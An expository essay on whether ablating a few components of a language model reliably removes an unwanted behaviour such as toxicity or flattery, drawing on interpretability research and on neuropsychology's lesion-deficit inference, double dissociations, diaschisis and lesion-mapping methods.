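# Can ablating a few components reliably remove an unwanted model behaviour?

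## Ablation, and the argument from a local effect to removal

Ablation means disabling one part of a trained neural network to find out what that part contributes. The method resembles lesion studies in neurology, where researchers infer what a brain region does from what patients can no longer do after it is damaged. Networks are much easier to study than brains because experimenters can measure and set every internal quantity exactly, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023).

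Ablation means switching off parts of a model. In language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, switching off a handful of parts sometimes largely stops the model from producing insults or flattery. Leaving those parts off may rid the model of the behaviour, but that conclusion rests on several assumptions that the experiment does not test.

### The parts of a transformer

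Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and is trained to predict the next token (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a series of layers, each with attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head at the last word of a sentence can retrieve a name from the beginning. The MLP works on one token's vector at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number,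 and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the MLP's output in proportion to its activity. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP.

No head or MLP layer overwrites the vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have written. A last matrix, W, converts the final sum into logits:

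logits = (token vector + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs) × W

Because this step is linear, any logit can be split into separate contributions, one from each component, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows. A component here is any part of a model that can be switched off separately. In practice, the split is somewhat approximate because of a rescaling step just before the end.

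A component's direct effect is what it adds to a logit itself. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when the component is ablated, including any change caused by later components, whose input no longer includes its contribution. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head's direct effect on the logit of the right answer is 0.5, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3. This compensation is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) computes a similar quantity by summing the changes in the direct effects of all later layers after an ablation. Later components can also change in the opposite direction, so that ablation lowers the logit by more than the direct effect.

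### What goes in the gap

Ablating a component means replacing its output with another value, because later components use that output in their own calculations. Zero ablation uses zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some collection of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on another, randomly chosen text.

Zeroing a component can do more than remove the information it carries, because zero can be a very unusual value for its output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It found zero ablation noisy, and suggests that later components may rely on a component's average output as a constant. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case in Meta's LLaMA2-7B,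 where at most four numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the typical one. Setting those four to zero at a single layer raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 5.47 to infinity, while setting them to their averages left it at 5.47. The model depends on these numbers being present, even though they carry almost no information about the particular text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on more models and found that the harm varied widely. Zeroing raised perplexity from 7.26 to about 18,441 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4.

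Mean ablation avoids this problem but requires choosing which texts to average over. It removes the information that varies across those texts and keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because averaging over the task's own sentences would have preserved a useful clue, that one name occurs twice.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with one that the component really produces on a different text, which may give the rest of the model false information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of the component's information about the input, from spoofing, the harm done by false or incoherent information in the replacement. To separate the two, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. For the median component on the name-completion task, the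 loss under this constant was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation, so most of the loss measured by the usual methods came from spoofing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the point on a numerical scale. They take pairs of statements, one true and one false, and a component whose value differs between the two. If m is the midpoint of the two values, v the replacement, and Δ the partner statement's value minus the statement's own, the ablation administers a dose

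λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where 1 means an untouched signal, 0 means no signal, and −1 means the signal of the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one (the numbers are invented). Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which overshoots a complete reversal. On the false statement the dose is +2: the "ablation" doubles the signal that the experimenter wanted gone.

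Zero ablation is still useful as a test of complete removal. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses it this way, partly because the effects of mean ablation hardly differed between groups of heads. A developer who plans to ship the ablated model also has a different interest from a scientist measuring a component's contribution, because the replacement value, along with any spoofing harm, stays in the product permanently.

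### Heads, connections, weights and directions

The effect of an ablation also depends on the unit removed. Ablating a head removes its output from the input of every later component, whereas ablating a connection removes it from the input of only one. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, describe GPT-2 small as a graph of 158 nodes (heads, MLP layers, input and output) joined by 11,611 connections. When they cut a connection, they replace the earlier node's output with zero or its average, but only in the later node's input. They work at this level because one component often has several unrelated functions.

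A weight is a single entry in one of the model's matrices. Setting it to zero changes one multiplication. In a simple network where each connection is one weight, ablating the weight is the same as ablating the connection.

A direction is a unit vector u in the space of the residual stream, and it doesn't belong to any particular component. Ablating it means replacing each vector h with h − (h·u)u, which removes the part of h that lies along u and leaves the rest. Elhage and colleagues explain that the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave identically. A piece of information may therefore lie along a direction that doesn't align with any coordinate axis and to which dozens of heads and neurons contribute. Ablating that direction removes their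 combined signal along it while leaving their other contributions in place.

### What would count as removal

Developers may want to remove a disposition or a capability. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way when able to, such as flattering the user. A capability is something a model can do when prompted or trained to, whether or not it tends to. For example, a model may be able to write abuse but almost never do so. To remove a disposition, developers only need the model to stop the behaviour, and the underlying ability can remain. Showing that a capability is gone is much harder, because they have to show that no prompt and no modest amount of training brings it out.

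Li and colleagues give a formal definition of removal that covers both. They take a behaviour to be a distribution D of inputs and outputs on which the model M has a low loss, meaning that it predicts the outputs well: L(M, D) < K for some threshold K. Removing the behaviour means producing a new model M* such that

L(M*, D) > K, and L(M*, D′) ≤ L(M, D′) for every behaviour D′ that has no overlap with D.

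The condition on D, efficacy, is that the model has become bad at the unwanted behaviour, and the condition on D′, specificity, is that it has become no worse at anything else. Li and colleagues reduced a disposition, GPT-2 small's toxic language, by cutting 12 connections. They also tried to remove a capability, recognising the handwritten digit 3, from a network with 50 hidden neurons. To stop their method from just cutting off the output for "3", they made digits share outputs in pairs. The method found 400 connections, out of about 38,000, whose ablation reduced accuracy on unseen 3s from nearly perfect to 21%, where guessing would score 20%. Accuracy on the other digits fell from 99% to 97%. Because of that drop, even this result probably fails a strict reading of the definition, though in practice researchers tolerate small losses.

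The definition is lenient in other respects. Loss over D is an average, so a model can satisfy the efficacy condition and still perform the behaviour perfectly on one input in a hundred. The definition also doesn't cover further training, and a network that scores at chance on 3s might relearn them from a few examples.

### The removal argument

The inference from "ablating this part stops the behaviour in tests" to "ablating it reliably removes the behaviour" needs five premises.

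1. The experimenters measured the effect correctly: the behaviour stopped because the model lost what the part contributes.
2. The remaining parts go on working as they did before.
3. Nothing else in the model can produce the behaviour once the part is gone, on any input that matters.
4. The part does no other work that the model needs.
5. The behaviour does not come back under pressure or further training.

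A bad replacement value can make the premise about measurement false, and so can a missing control, because almost any network gets worse when it loses enough parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore compares ablating the components that seem to matter for a task with ablating a random set of the same size and type. For five of the six tasks, the chosen heads and MLP layers clearly mattered more than the random set. For the sixth, a Boolean logic task, they hardly mattered more, although the same components had been picked across many examples. The choice of components also depends on the search method. Two standard methods applied to the same task picked sets with an average overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks picked sets with an overlap of 0.56.

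In research on brain damage, the premise that the remaining parts go on working as before is called the locality assumption. The gap between direct and total effect is a sign that this assumption fails, and GPT-2 small has backup heads that contribute little until other heads are removed. This failure weakens the removal argument only in some cases, because a test of the model's final output already includes the other parts' response, at least on the inputs tested. It matters when someone extrapolates to other inputs, on which that response may differ, or predicts the result of a removal from direct effects alone.

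Large components are much less specific to one task than small ones. Across six tasks and five models, Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own heads and MLP layers lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's set (5.4 points with their second search method). For sets of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. But the important neurons also varied more between examples. In the median case, only 3.9% of the neurons that mattered for one example belonged to the set that recurred in at least half of the examples, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP layers. Ablating neurons therefore spares other abilities, but carries a greater risk that the behaviour will arise through different neurons on the next input. Li and Subramani add that their results apply less directly to interventions on directions.

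Testing whether an ablated behaviour will return requires trying to bring it back, either with prompts designed to elicit it or with more training. Experiments on a fixed model with ordinary prompts provide no evidence on this question. The test is essential for a capability, because the term includes what a model can do after a little training.

### How reliable is "reliably"?

For ordinary users, a removal is reliable if the behaviour is very rare on the inputs people usually send. Testing can establish this reasonably well. If the behaviour never appears in 1,000 conversations drawn at random from real use, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 0.3%.

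Failures on rare inputs are harder to detect. If the behaviour survives in one conversation in a million, a test of 1,000 conversations will almost certainly miss it, but it will occur about ten times a day in a service with ten million daily conversations. For such cases, a developer needs either a deliberate search for unusual inputs or a good understanding of every route by which the model could produce the behaviour.

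How often the behaviour occurs hardly matters against a determined adversary, who chooses the input and needs only one that works. If the weights are public, the adversary can also retrain the model. Against such an adversary, the premises about other routes to the behaviour and about its return must hold in the worst case.

A careful ablation experiment can mislead if its prompts trigger only one of the components that cause a behaviour. In an invented example, a model agrees with the user whenever a certain sum is above zero. Head A adds 3 to the sum if the user writes "I think", head B adds 3 if the user claims a profession, and the rest of the model contributes −1. A researcher tests 1,000 prompts that begin with "I think" and don't mention a job. The sum is 2 each time, and the model always agrees. With head A ablated, the sum is −1 and the model never agrees. Ablating other heads at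 random changes nothing, so the effect is real. But head B still works, so even with head A ablated, the sum is 2 when a user writes "Speaking as a doctor", and the model agrees.

The other route existed before head A was ablated, but the test prompts never used it. No part of the model compensated for the loss of head A. Wang and colleagues describe a case that is easier to detect, in which a model has two identical circuits and either is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablating one circuit leaves the behaviour in place, so the researcher sees at once that something else is producing it. The same would have happened here if a few of the thousand prompts had begun "Speaking as a doctor, I think". On those prompts, the sum would have dropped from 5 to 2, and the model would still have agreed.

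## What a deficit after brain damage shows about the damaged part

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined a dying man named Leborgne, who for about twenty years had said little more than the syllable "tan", although he seemed to understand much of what people said to him. The autopsy showed damage to the left frontal lobe. Within months Broca found damage in much the same place in a second patient, Lelong, who could say only about five words. Broca concluded that producing speech depends on this region. Neurologists have reasoned this way ever since. If function F disappears after damage to region X, they infer that F requires X.

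The argument for removal also starts from a deficit after damage, but it draws a broader conclusion. Broca wanted to know what the damaged region does in a healthy brain, and even that has turned out to be hard to infer. A developer wants to know what a model will do without the ablated components on every input that matters.

If damage to region X causes the loss of function F, other regions may still contribute to F, and X may have other functions. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), calls these the questions of localisation and dedication. The American psychologist Karl Lashley showed that the answers can differ greatly between tasks by removing pieces of cortex from rats and testing what they could still do. Destroying one visual area abolished the habit of telling bright from dark, and damage anywhere else left it intact. Destroying the same area also abolished the rats' ability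 to run a maze, but so did destroying any other area of equal size. Any lesion larger than 15% of the cortex seriously impaired rats in a complex maze, while rats could lose up to half of the cortex and still run a simpler one.

For the maze, then, the size of the damage predicted the loss better than its location. A researcher who removed only the visual area and tested only the maze would have concluded that maze-running depended specifically on that area. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, discussing these results in 1955, suggested that any sizeable lesion may have a specific effect that depends on its location and a general effect that depends on its size. Separating the two requires a comparison with a lesion of equal size elsewhere. Li and Subramani's random sets of components provide that comparison in a language model.

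### One dissociation, and a second in the opposite direction

When damage impairs one task and spares another, neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. It doesn't show that the damaged part serves only the impaired task, because that task may just be the harder one. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a bad knee, who may walk normally but be unable to run, even though walking also involves the knee.

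After surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobes on both sides, the patient known as HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. Most psychologists in the 1960s thought that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. HM's case fitted that theory, because the surgery might have destroyed only what long-term memory needs in addition to short-term memory. Then Elizabeth Warrington described KF, a patient with damage on the left side of the brain. KF could repeat only the first of two digits, but had a normal ability to learn new material for the long term. The psychologist Tim Shallice at first told Warrington that this was "theoretically impossible". If long-term memory needed everything that short-term memory needs, KF should have lost both.

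HM and KF form a double dissociation, in which one patient fails task A but manages task B, and the other does the reverse. Teuber, who introduced the term, also required the two lesions to be in different places, but later researchers often dropped this condition. Task difficulty alone can't explain the pattern, because A would have to be harder than B for one patient and easier for the other.

In *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), Bullinaria cites two patients with contrasting reading disorders. Patient KT read 100% of regular words and invented non-words, but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which break the usual rules of pronunciation. Patient WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words. One explanation is that people read by two routes, one that looks up whole words and one that applies spelling rules, and that each patient had lost a different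 route.

Two patients can have opposite strengths even when both tasks depend on a single system. Suppose performance on task A holds up until the damage is severe and then collapses, while performance on task B declines steadily. To use invented numbers, a mildly damaged patient might score 95% on A and 60% on B, and a severely damaged one 5% on A and 20% on B. Each patient is better at a different task, but the mildly damaged patient beats the other at both, so different amounts of damage to one system can explain the scores. Shallice therefore argued for comparing the patients with each other on each task. Assuming damage never improves performance, we can rule out different amounts of damage to one system only if each patient beats the other on one task. KT beats WB on non-words by 100% to 0%, and WB beats KT on irregular words if WB's 90% score for real words holds for them too.

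### The locality assumption

Neuropsychologists who infer the structure of the healthy mind from a deficit usually rely on the locality assumption, that the undamaged parts work as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, argued that this assumption is probably not correct in general. The psychologist Max Coltheart holds a closely related view, which he calls subtractivity, that brain damage can remove components or connections but can't add new ones. Davies notes that a patient who finds a way round a deficit doesn't necessarily violate subtractivity, because the workaround may just use intact components in a new way, so the behaviour can come back even where subtractivity holds.

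Farah objected to the locality assumption, which holds that when one part of the mind is damaged the rest carry on unchanged, because she thought the parts depend on one another too much. Her three examples were patients who lose their knowledge of living things, patients who have trouble disengaging their visual attention, and patients who no longer consciously recognise faces. She argued that in each case dropping the assumption leads to a more plausible account of the healthy mind.

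The living-things case is based on an earlier computer model by Farah and McClelland (1991), described in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*. Patient JBR, who had brain damage from a herpes infection, identified 90% of pictures of nonliving things but only 6% of pictures of living things. JBR defined a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers", but answered "don't know" for a parrot. Patients VER and YOT, who had had large strokes, showed the opposite pattern. When they matched spoken words to pictures, VER was right for 86% of animals and 63% of objects, and YOT for 86% and 67%. We can't compare their scores directly with JBR's because the tasks were different, but the direction of the difference is clear.

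The obvious explanation is that the brain stores knowledge of living and nonliving things separately. Warrington and her colleagues proposed instead that it separates knowledge of how things look from knowledge of what they do or are for, and that we tell living things apart mainly by how they look. Damage to visual knowledge would then impair knowledge of animals most. But such patients also lose non-visual knowledge. One identified only 58% of animals from non-visual descriptions that healthy people rated as easy, such as a farm animal that supplies milk. If undamaged parts keep working as before, that knowledge should have survived.

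Farah and McClelland first checked how the balance of visual and functional knowledge differs between living and nonliving things. They asked 42 students to underline words in dictionary definitions. Half the students marked descriptions of appearance, and the other half marked descriptions of function. The ratio of visual to functional descriptions was 7.7 to 1 for living things and 1.4 to 1 for nonliving things.

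They then built a network with 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meaning. Of the meaning units, 60 were visual and 20 functional, following the overall ratio in the definitions. Ten living and ten nonliving things each had a random pattern of values over these units. A living thing used 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units on average, and a nonliving thing used 9.4 and 6.7. The network had no separate units for living things. Farah and McClelland trained it to produce the right meaning and name from a picture, and the right meaning and picture from a name. Finally, they destroyed a growing share of the visual units and counted how often the output was closer to the correct pattern than to any of the other 19.

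They also measured how well the functional units alone reproduced their correct pattern, on a scale where the undamaged network scores 1.

| Visual units destroyed | Correct, living | Correct, nonliving | Functional match, living | Functional match, nonliving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 86% | 91% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 22% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 5% | 73% | 0.65 | 0.81 |

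Destroying 99% of the functional units instead had the opposite effect. The network got every living thing right but only 73% of the nonliving things. It therefore produced a double dissociation between living and nonliving things, although it had no separate part for either.

The locality assumption fails in the last two columns. Farah and McClelland had damaged no functional units, yet those units no longer reached their proper values, especially for living things. Each unit holds its value partly because the other units in the pattern support it. A living thing has about two functional units and sixteen visual ones, so losing most of the visual units leaves too little support. A nonliving thing has more functional units, and they support one another. This also explains why the patients had lost non-visual knowledge of animals. Four variants of the network, with different training or different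 proportions of units, gave the same overall result.

JBR's brain may not work like this. According to Malharin and colleagues, evidence from patients has contradicted most predictions of the theory that knowledge is divided into sensory and functional kinds. The network is still a valid counterexample to the inference, because its builders knew its structure and a neuropsychologist looking only at its errors would have got that structure wrong. The network also performed poorly on functional knowledge while its functional units and the connections among them were still in place, so a deficit does not show that everything encoding the knowledge has been removed.

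Some readers took Farah to be denying that the mind has any modules, meaning parts that do their work largely independently of the rest. Farah (1997), in *More interactions on the interactive brain*, replied that the claim was only that modularity does not always hold, not that it never does. David Plaut, another psychologist who builds such networks, disagreed with Farah about what the models undermine (Plaut 1994, *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption*). Even Farah's modest claim makes removing a part harder, because if locality holds for some parts and fails for others, a developer has to test it for each one.

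### Double dissociations without separate modules

Farah and McClelland's network has two groups of meaning units, each more important for one of the categories. In 1995 Plaut lesioned a network with a less clear division. The network read words by turning their spelling into a meaning. A forward pathway produced a rough version of the meaning, and a loop through "clean-up" units then refined it. Both pathways handled every word, whether concrete or abstract.

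Davies reports that when Plaut removed 20% of the connections at the start of the forward pathway, the network became much worse at abstract words and kept more of its ability with concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units harmed concrete words more. A concrete word has more features of meaning than an abstract one, so during training the loop between the meaning and clean-up units develops a stronger pull towards its meaning. The network can therefore reach a concrete word's meaning from a poor first approximation, but damage to the loop affects concrete words more.

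Malharin and colleagues point out that random damage to either the forward pathway or the loop alone could produce either deficit, depending on which connections were lost. This holds even if the two count as modules of a kind because they do different jobs. They repeated the experiment on a simpler network with only two sets of units, one for spelling and one for meaning. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections between the spelling and meaning units usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the reverse. When damage to the connections among the meaning units hurt one kind of word disproportionately, it was always concrete words. This is weaker evidence than a pair like KT and WB, because Malharin and colleagues counted a copy as showing a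 deficit whenever it did worse on one kind of word, however small the difference.

Bullinaria considers Plaut's result "more a different use of terminology than a different conclusion". In earlier work with Nick Chater, he had found that networks without modules produce only single dissociations, as long as they are large enough that individual neurons don't act as modules. Regular items survive damage better than irregular ones because many training examples push the connections in the same direction. But Bullinaria also found that damage spread across a whole network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones, because frequent practice protects an item much as regularity does.

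How often this happens matters as much as whether it can. Davies describes an experiment by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow, who trained a single network to form plurals and past tenses and then damaged it in 13,720 different ways, each time removing a random 1% of its connections. By their strictest standard, an ability was intact at 95% or more of its original level and impaired at 50% or less. In 126 cases the network lost irregular verbs and kept regular ones. In exactly one case it did the reverse. The chance that two randomly chosen cases form a double dissociation is therefore

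2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million.

That is very unlikely for two patients who turn up by chance. But researchers don't choose their pairs at random, and Plunkett and Bandelow found such a pair by searching through thousands of lesions. Anyone who ablates thousands of parts of a language model and reports the most striking pair, including a double dissociation between two abilities, has to allow for the same selection.

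### What one may still infer

John Dunn and Kim Kirsner have been among the most persistent critics of inferring separate modules from a double dissociation. According to Bullinaria, they showed in 1988 that one cannot generally justify this inference. They returned to the question in a 2003 editorial, *What can we infer from double dissociations?*

*How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) uses food allergies to argue that a double dissociation can occur without separate systems. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. This is a perfect double dissociation, yet people don't have one digestive system for prawns and another for peanuts. Nearly all of the machinery is shared, and a small difference in chemistry accounts for the pattern.

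Another of Chater's examples concerns backups. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally involve the legs and the right hand. Someone who injures their right hand can still pick fruit with the left, but their writing is badly impaired. Someone who injures their legs can still write from a chair, but can't reach the fruit. The double dissociation arises entirely because each task has a backup for a different part. This example bears most directly on ablation, because a behaviour that survives the loss of a component may have depended on that component until it was lost.

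Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for uncovering the structure of the mind. Researchers have to judge each case on its merits, but even a single dissociation in patients can be strong evidence if a whole class of models can't reproduce it.

Davies accepts that no deductive rule leads from a double dissociation to separate modules, but thinks that few neuropsychologists ever relied on one. In his view they infer the best of the available explanations, as other scientists do, and a double dissociation shifts the odds between theories. If T₂ is the theory that two tasks have separate routes, T₁ the theory that they share one, and D the double dissociation, then by Bayes' theorem

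P(T₂ | D) / P(T₁ | D) = [P(D | T₂) / P(D | T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)].

Davies illustrates this with an imaginary brain that has only two places to damage. Suppose that a shared route yields a double dissociation with probability 0.001. If separate routes are spread over the whole brain, the probability is also 0.001. If each has its own place, the probability is 0.1 when the two patients have damage in different places and zero when they have it in the same place. If these two arrangements are equally likely, and the patients are equally likely to have damage in the same place or in different places, the average for separate routes is 0.0255, so the double dissociation multiplies the odds in their favour by 25.5. Learning that the damage was in different places raises the factor to 50.5. That extra support depends on the two brains having the same layout. If the routes are just as likely to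 have swapped places from one patient to the other, the factor falls back to 25.5.

I find no real contradiction between Chater and Davies here.

Chater rejects double dissociation as a general rule, while Davies defends it as one piece of evidence among others. The probabilities in Davies's example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a human brain. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* is harsher than either, arguing that strong dissociations are rare and that researchers should consider all the effects of a lesion, not just the unusually selective ones.

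### Distant failures and second lesions

In living brains, damage to one region can also stop an undamaged region from working normally, by cutting off input it usually receives. The Zurich neurologist Constantin von Monakow named this diaschisis in the early twentieth century. After a stroke in one half of the cerebrum, for example, blood flow and metabolism often fall in the opposite half of the cerebellum, which the stroke did not damage.

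Diaschisis, the disruption of intact tissue by damage elsewhere in the brain, can fade, and some lost abilities then return. A neurologist who examines a patient in the first days after a stroke may therefore attribute deficits to the dead tissue when they come from disrupted tissue elsewhere. LLaMA2-7B collapsed in a similar way when Sun and colleagues set four activations to zero. The rest of the model was intact but lacked a constant that it normally receives.

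Further damage sometimes restores a function. In 1966 the American neuroscientist James Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of the brain in cats, which then ignored objects in the opposite half of their visual field. When he also removed the superior colliculus, part of the midbrain, on the other side of the brain, the cats began to turn towards those objects again. The classical inference from the first deficit, that turning towards the objects requires the removed cortex, was therefore wrong.

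The usual explanation is that the colliculus on the side of the first lesion could still guide these movements, but it had lost its normal excitation from the cortex while inhibition from the other side of the brain continued. The second operation removed that inhibition. The cats recovered the ability to turn towards things, but not normal vision. Neurologists have seen comparable cases in people, including a patient who ignored the left side of space after one stroke and stopped doing so after a second stroke in the other hemisphere.

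Farah and McClelland's network shows a small effect of the same kind. In another experiment, they cut connections from the name units to the visual meaning units. The network got 66% of nonliving things right from their names when they cut 80% of these connections, but 80% right when they cut all of them. After the partial cut, the remaining connections sent garbled signals that prevented the functional units from filling in the correct meaning.

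### Needed in that brain, for that task, at that time

A loss of function after brain damage supports the conclusion that the damaged part was necessary in that brain, for that task, at the time of the test, provided that a lesion of equal size elsewhere doesn't cause the same loss.

The restriction to one brain matters because people may divide the same work differently. Many patients who lose their knowledge of word meanings also misread irregular words, but some still read them correctly. Plaut and colleagues suggest that before the injury some people relied on meaning to read these words, while others had also learned to go directly from spelling to sound. Coltheart objects that this explanation is circular, since nobody had measured the difference beforehand. Ablation researchers avoid this problem when they work with copies of one model, which are identical, but they face it again when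 a developer trains a new version.

In Lashley's experiments, the same lesion could ruin a rat's performance in a complex maze without affecting its performance in a simple one, so the effect of damage can depend on the task. For a language model, a new kind of prompt can amount to a new task, and ablating the same components may have a different effect there.

The time of the test matters because the state of the remaining parts can change. Sprague's cats needed their visual cortex to turn towards objects only while the inhibition from the other side continued. After the first operation, they had lost the disposition to turn but kept the capability, and a test of their ordinary behaviour would not have shown that the capability remained.

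## How lesion maps go wrong

Researchers can't infer what a brain region does from a deficit unless they know which damage caused the deficit. One patient is rarely enough to show this, because a stroke usually destroys much more tissue than one function depends on, so researchers combine scans from many patients. With the standard method, they can identify the wrong region with high confidence, even in a large study. The first premise of the removal argument, that the experimenters measured the effect correctly, can then be false.

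### One test per location

Lesion-deficit mapping starts by aligning every patient's scan to a standard brain and marking the damaged tissue. Software divides the brain into voxels, cubes a few millimetres wide. At each voxel, a statistical test checks whether patients with damage there have the deficit more often than other patients. The voxels that pass a significance threshold make up the map.

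Each test leaves out damage everywhere else, which can cause errors because damage at one voxel is often related to damage at others. Many of these studies use stroke patients, and when a clot blocks an artery, the tissue it supplies tends to die together, whatever that tissue does.

In an invented example, a function depends on area A, which has three parts, and losing any one part abolishes the function. Area B is irrelevant to the function but lies on the same artery. Thirty patients have the deficit. All of them have lost B, and a different ten have lost each part of A. Another thirty patients had strokes elsewhere and have no deficit. At any point in A, 10 of the 30 patients with the deficit have damage, compared with none of the 30 without it. In B, all 30 patients with the deficit have damage and none of the others do, so B looks like the better explanation in the test.

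Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how far this problem shifts a map. Nobody knows for certain where a real function is located, so they invented deficits with known locations. Using scans of 581 stroke patients, they picked a voxel and labelled every patient whose lesion included it as having the deficit. They then ran the standard analysis and measured the distance from the chosen voxel to the centre of the resulting map. The average error over 90,469 voxels was 15.7 mm, enough to move a function into a different lobe. The errors tended to follow the branching of the arteries, so adding patients doesn't correct them and only makes the wrong location look more certain.

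Few real functions depend on a single voxel, so Mah and colleagues repeated the exercise with Brodmann areas, a standard division of the cortex. A patient now had a 90% chance of the deficit if the lesion covered at least a fifth of the chosen area. The average error was 15.9 mm.

Their most telling case is neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of space. Some evidence links neglect to Brodmann area 39 in the parietal lobe and area 44 in the frontal lobe, but a well-known lesion study placed it in the superior temporal gyrus. Mah and colleagues simulated a deficit that followed damage to either area 39 or area 44, and the standard analysis put its centre in the superior temporal gyrus. The published result could therefore have arisen even if that gyrus plays no part in neglect, though the simulation doesn't show where neglect does arise.

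The bias comes from the shape of the lesions and would remain even if the brain were very simple. Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018), in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, imagine a disease that destroys single voxels at random. Given enough patients, the standard method would produce a broadly accurate map, even of a function that depends on several interacting areas. Ablation in a language model resembles this imaginary disease, because an experimenter can switch off any head or neuron on its own. Ablating a whole layer loses that advantage, because it removes everything in the layer together, much as a blocked artery damages the whole region it supplies.

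### Scoring the methods against a known cause

Many researchers adjust their maps for the total size of each patient's lesion to correct them. Nachev (2014) argued in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis* that this only increases the error. Lesions that reach the cortex are generally larger than deeper ones, so the adjustment biases the map against the cortex. Mah and colleagues recommended multivariate methods, which analyse damage across the whole brain at once. One such method recovered both areas in their neglect simulation.

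In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) compared these remedies on the same 581 scans, divided into 41 Brodmann areas. They made one or two areas responsible for an invented function and calculated each patient's score from the damage to those areas. They then tested whether four methods could identify those areas from the lesions and scores alone. Two methods examined one area at a time, and two were multivariate.

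One of the multivariate methods estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could restore the parts of a completely damaged system. If v is the system's score with only the listed parts intact, then for a system with two parts, A and B,

Shapley value of A = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(B)].

Suppose a system scores 100 with components A and B both intact, 90 with only A, 60 with only B, and 0 with neither. Restoring A adds 90 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after B, so A's Shapley value is the average, 65. The same calculation gives B a value of 35, and the two values add up to the full 100. In contrast, removing only A from the intact system lowers the score by 40 points, and removing only B lowers it by 10. These losses add up to only 50 because each component compensates for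 much of the other's loss.

A Shapley value doesn't predict what happens when someone removes the part. If two parts together score 100, each has a value of 50 whether either alone is enough for that score or the system needs both. Removing one part changes nothing if the other is enough, but reduces the score to 0 if both are needed. A developer planning a removal needs the score for the combination of parts that will be left.

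Forty-one areas can each be damaged or intact, which gives 2⁴¹ combinations, or about 2.2 trillion, but Zavaglia and colleagues had 581 patients. They trained a statistical model on those patients to predict the missing scores, and averaged over a sample of the possible orders. Someone studying a language model can measure the sampled combinations directly.

The table gives the share of the total inferred contribution that each method assigned to the wrong areas. "All-or-nothing" means that an area counted as either damaged or intact, and "graded" means that the score fell in proportion to the damage.

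| Simulated cause | One area at a time | Same, adjusted for lesion size | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One area, all-or-nothing | 88% | 26% | 0% |
| One area, graded | 87% | 83% | 7% |
| Two redundant areas, all-or-nothing | 86% | not reported | 12% |
| Two redundant areas, graded | 87% | not reported | 19% |

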